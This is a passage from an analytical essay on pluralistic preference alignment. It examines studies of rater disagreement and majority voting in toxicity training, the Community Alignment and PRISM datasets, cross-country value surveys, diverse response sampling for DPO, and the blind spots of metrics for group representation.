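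The experiment shows that the choice of raters changes the model, but it doesn't show whether each group prefers the model trained on its own ratings. Black participants rated more of the original answers as emotionally aware, yet the model trained on their ratings scored lower on emotional awareness. GPT-4o-mini may judge emotional awareness more like White and liberal participants do. To test this, the researchers would have needed members of each group to judge the trained models.

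A related experiment pooled two criteria instead of two groups. Training on toxicity ratings alone lowered the toxicity score by 0.243. Adding pairs labelled for emotional awareness shrank that reduction to 0.159, and emotional awareness improved no more than it did when training on those pairs alone. This is an example of hidden context in real data, because the loss doesn't include which criterion produced each label. The two criteria often conflict, as raters also called 21% of the emotionally aware answers toxic.

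### Majority votes and toxicity

For the study's best-known result, on how to handle disagreement between raters, Ali and colleagues built five training sets from the same toxicity ratings and measured how much training on each one lowered the toxicity score.

| Training data | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating of each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
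| One rating per answer, at random | −0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. The researchers conclude that disagreement among annotators contains information about safety, and that majority voting weakens alignment by suppressing minority perspectives.

The result clearly shows that discarding ratings hurts the model, but it is weaker evidence about minorities. Keeping every rating gives the model about three times as many labels, which would help even if everyone had the same taste. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because averaging, like discarding, leaves one label per answer, and it did nearly as well as keeping every rating. But averaging doesn't preserve a minority's view either. If two raters choose 1 ("strongly disagree") and a third chooses 5 ("strongly agree"), the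 average rounds to 2 ("disagree").

A more likely reason for the gap is that three people rating on a five-point scale often have no majority. Two raters who disagree always tie, and three raters who choose at random would all give different answers 48% of the time. Ali and colleagues broke ties randomly, so their majority vote must often have been one person's rating, whereas an average uses all three. The majority vote did little better than choosing a rating at random.

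The toxicity score also comes from a single judge, and that judge can rate a model as less toxic whichever group's preferences dominate. To validate the judge, two experts scored 50 responses and agreed with it 85% of the time.

Some limits apply to all of the study's results. Conservatives made up 19% of the participants and people over 60 only 4%. All the prompts concerned gender, and the seven models had little or no safety training, so their toxicity could fall a lot.

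The experiment on rating scales supports the argument that binary labels lose information about strength. Training on five-point ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, on three-point ratings by 0.225 and on binary ratings by 0.198. However, the researchers made the coarser scales by merging categories after collecting the ratings, and the binary version also had less data because it dropped neutral ratings.

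### Community Alignment and PRISM

Three raters per answer are too few to show how a population divides. Larger datasets record more judgments and often who made them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset and compared it with two others.

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
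| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Individual annotators' labels kept | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

The annotators of the Community Alignment dataset live in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each comparison, they chose one of four responses. They were instructed to follow their own opinion, not what the company might value. They also explained 44% of their choices in writing, which may help distinguish taste from mistakes.

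The datasets suit different methods. HH-RLHF doesn't identify annotators, so a developer can't use it to infer hidden groups from several labels by the same person. PRISM and Community Alignment both allow this, and Community Alignment has more than three times as many labels per person. Only Community Alignment gives vote fractions, but they are rough estimates because they come from ten annotators. If 70% of the population prefers a response, the share among ten annotators has a standard error of about 14 points.

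### Fifteen thousand people and 21 models

To measure how much people's preferences vary, Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people, a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for help with public speaking, and chose among four responses to each. One was the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. The researchers selected the other three to cover a range of values, usually one response at each end of a scale and one in the middle.

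Most prompts used one of two scales from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasize autonomy and tolerance.

People's choices on both scales varied widely within every country but differed little between countries. The scales come from a survey in which countries differ a great deal, and the researchers suggest that everyday prompts are less political than the survey questions. Ali and colleagues also found no significant effect of country on ratings, so weights based on country may miss most of the disagreement about everyday requests.

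Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 models and had GPT-4o place their answers on the scales. In English, nearly all the models had average scores on the secular-rational and self-expression side. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers. The models covered only 41% of people, counting a person as covered if they scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring model.

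The 41% figure leaves out every choice of the default Llama answer. People chose that answer 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with 25% expected by chance. Counting choices therefore makes a released model look popular, especially with Americans, even though comparing values makes the models look unrepresentative. Someone may pick the default answer for its clarity and still want different values in other answers. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer models may differ.

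### Why similar responses hide a taste

Models that give similar answers are also poor sources of responses to compare. Suppose a is a traditional answer to a prompt and b is a secular one. The pair's push on the score of a is proportional to the pair weight μ(a,b). If no model writes a, the pair never occurs, so μ(a,b) = 0 and the push is zero whatever the group weights are. Annotators instead see two secular answers, and those who would have preferred a traditional one choose by length or tone, or nearly at random. Their labels then look like noise or like agreement with everyone else.

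In the study, a set of four ordinary samples from a model contained at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. If the samples were independent, about 4% of answers would be traditional, and about 8% of random pairs would pair a traditional answer with another kind. Out of 10,000 pairs, a group that supplied a tenth of the labels would have judged roughly 80 such pairs. Raising the group's share of the total weight from a tenth to a half would multiply the influence of those 80 labels, and of any errors in them, by five without adding information.

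Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on training with the prompts from PRISM. They used GPT-4o as the annotator and had it always choose the response closer to one target value. The candidate responses came from one model, from the 21 models that PRISM used, or from one model that wrote four responses at once when told to "represent diverse values". Zhang and colleagues call this last method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely. The table shows how often GPT-4o found the answers of a DPO-trained Llama-3.3-70B closer to the target than those of the original model.

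| Target value | Samples from one model | Samples from 21 models | Diverse responses from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |

With ordinary samples, DPO hardly moved the model towards traditional values, even though every label favoured them. Sampling from 21 models helped only slightly because their answers were so similar. GPT-4o both produced the labels and scored the results, so the last column partly reflects GPT-4o's interpretation of each value. The columns can still be compared fairly because GPT-4o scored all of them.

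Negatively correlated sampling isn't neutral either, because it gives more weight to pairs of contrasting responses, and pair weights affect which response ranks highest when groups are mixed. The model that generates the candidates also determines which values count as diverse. Still, this seems a better starting point than ordinary sampling, because a developer can down-weight pairs that occur too often but can't up-weight pairs that are missing.

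### Measuring representation

Researchers use several measures to check whether a trained model represents a group, and each has a blind spot.

| Measure | What it compares | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per group | The model's ordering of held-out pairs with the group's labels | How often the policy gives the group's answer |
| Worst-group regret | The reward a group gets with the reward its own policy would give it | Mistakes in the groups or in the scale of their rewards |
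| Calibration | Predicted preference probabilities with actual vote fractions | Who cast the votes, and how often the policy gives each answer |
| Share of sampled answers | The answers the policy writes with those each group favours | The quality of the answers, and errors in sorting them |

In the earlier population, 70% want a and 30% want b, and the reference policy is uniform. DPO fits the 70% exactly, so at every β its predictions are perfectly calibrated and its accuracy is 100% for the majority and 0% for the minority. But as β falls from 2 to 0.1, the share of b answers falls from 40% to 0.02%. Only the other two measures reflect this change. If a user loses one unit of reward by getting the other group's answer, the minority's regret rises from 0.60 to almost 1.

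Halpern et al. define pairwise calibration by how the reward functions order responses. They acknowledge that they could have used the policies' probabilities instead, and say they chose this definition mainly because reward functions are easier to work with.

Different measures can also rank the same methods in opposite orders. Li and colleagues compared methods for getting Gemma-2-9B, a language model, to predict how a population would vote on pairs of responses.

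| Method | Agreement with the majority | Squared error against vote fractions |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted probabilities | 80.7% | 0.116 |
| Temperature scaling | 80.7% | 0.084 |
| Fine-tuning on vote fractions | 83.1% | 0.097 |

Temperature scaling divides the model's log-odds by a constant, which moves overconfident predictions towards one half without changing the predicted winner. It reduces the error against the vote fractions by 28%. Fine-tuning is better than temperature scaling at predicting which option the majority chose but worse at predicting the size of the majority. A developer who looked only at agreement with the majority would therefore choose fine-tuning. The votes came from simulated personas, so the ranking might differ with real people.

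Results also depend on the form of the test. Zhang and colleagues cite Röttger and colleagues (2024), who found that the values in models' survey answers often don't match the values in their free text. The earlier experiments on GlobalOpinionQA measured how well models predicted each country's survey answers, so a model could do well on them and still write the same kind of essay, speech or advice for everyone.
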